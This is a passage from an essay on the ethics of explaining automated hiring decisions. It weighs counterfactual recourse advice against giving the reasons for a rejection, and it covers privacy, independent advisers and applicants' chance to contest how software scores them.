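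They also admit that counterfactuals may turn out to be the wrong tool, and say institutions should then use another. For a simple points system, the obvious alternative is for the employer to show the applicant her score sheet, with the pass mark and every addition and deduction. She would not need anyone to decide which line was the main reason. A model with thousands of interacting features has no such sheet, so the problem remains for the systems that are hardest to understand.

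### Giving both

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would let an institution give advice on recourse, provided it always explains the main reasons for its decision too. The letter to the older applicant could read: "Our software deducts four points from applicants over 55. Without this deduction, we would have invited you. If you had known SQL, you would have reached the pass mark despite the deduction."

An employer is unlikely to send that letter willingly, because it could easily lead to a lawsuit. Sending only the advice about SQL is safer for the employer and sounds more helpful. If employers can choose, applicants will therefore tend to get the advice without the reason, which is an argument for requiring employers to give the reason. Applicants who get both may still read the advice and pay little attention to the rest of the letter. Most people in the internship experiment followed the route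 they had read about, but the experiment did not test how they would respond to advice and reasons together.

Understanding alone, however, may leave a person with nothing to do. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that knowing which possibilities are closed is useful. The older applicant could skip the course and apply elsewhere. Reasons can also guide action directly, as when internship participants found faster routes with reason codes than with a counterfactual. But if the applicant's savings run out in two months and this employer has another vacancy, learning SQL may be her quickest way to a wage. Withholding the suggestion because the deduction is unjust would take that option away from her, and she can learn SQL and still complain about the deduction.

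Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, treat recourse as a recommendation rather than an explanation. This matters because one can tell a job seeker "Learning SQL would get you an interview" without making any claim about why the employer rejected her. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien take their ethical standards for good recommendations from the capability approach, which judges people's situation by what they are really able to do and be.

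By that standard, a free evening course is not a real option for a single parent without childcare. The approach also gives a better test of whether a set of suggestions is diverse, which is the example they use. A set that included a route into teaching or part-time work near home would give the analyst a wider choice of lives than three routes to the same job. An employment service could offer such a set, but a single employer could not, because it knows only its own vacancies.

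### The autonomy paradox

To meet these standards, an employer would need to know whether an applicant has children, savings or an illness. Asking would intrude on her privacy, which is part of autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox.

Collecting personal information to tailor advice can do harm even if it improves the advice. Barocas and colleagues use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Their example is a lender that reads social media to tailor its explanations. If the lender also judged borrowers by their friends, people would choose or hide friendships for the sake of their credit. An employer that asked about family plans to suggest a suitable course would create a similar problem, because applicants could not be sure it would ignore the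 answer when hiring.

Yet people give up private information without feeling less free. A client tells her lawyer intimate facts, leaves important decisions to him and may not understand all his answers. Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone would call this a loss of autonomy. Unlike an institution explaining its own decisions, a lawyer has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's best interests. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar duty for such institutions.

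Such a duty would be hard for an employer to fulfil, because the best advice for an applicant might be to join a competitor or to sue. It would be simpler for the employer to supply the criteria and for someone on the applicant's side to work out what to do about them. The applicant could then discuss her health and family with a union or an independent careers adviser without the employer finding out. Vredenburgh's free experts could do this work, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano likewise want representatives for people who are badly placed to act for themselves. A counsellor at an employment service is a less reliable choice if she can also put a client's benefit at risk.

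Some conflict remains under this arrangement. The adviser needs enough access to the model to test different routes, and employers may refuse this access to protect the model. Requiring her to keep the model confidential might reassure them, but she could then tell her client only part of what she knew.

### Who gets to describe the applicant

Even an ideal adviser has to work with the employer's view of the applicant. Autonomy also includes having some say in how others see one's experience and abilities. Suppose a nurse says in an interview that she is good at teamwork. If the interviewer takes this to mean that she gets on with everybody, she can explain that she once stopped a surgeon from operating on the wrong knee. Software that turns her recorded answers into a teamwork score of 2 out of 5 gives her no chance to explain what she meant.

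A counterfactual explanation would not restore it. "Had your teamwork score been 4, you would have been invited" assumes that the software measured teamwork and that she has too little of it. She may disagree with both claims. Contesting the score would help her more than recourse, but only if she can tell a person what the software got wrong.

The objection applies less to skills such as SQL, because it is possible to check whether a query returns the right records, and the standard is much the same in a bank and a hospital. Teamwork and creativity mean different things in different jobs, so a single score is more likely to misrepresent them. Human recruiters also misjudge people, and no employer can hold a long conversation with each of 10,000 applicants. But an employer could let applicants add an explanation to a score before a recruiter relies on it.

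Applicants already change how they describe themselves to suit software. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2026) reports research with more than 13,000 participants. Candidates who believed that an algorithm was judging them tended to stress their analytical strengths and play down qualities such as empathy and creativity, which made them harder to tell apart.

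They did this because of what they believed about algorithms, so accurate information could help. If the hospital's software does give higher scores for empathy, the nurse would have no reason to hide hers. But if it gives higher scores for sounding agreeable, she would learn from an accurate explanation to leave out the story about the surgeon, and the hospital would not find out that she speaks up when a patient is in danger.
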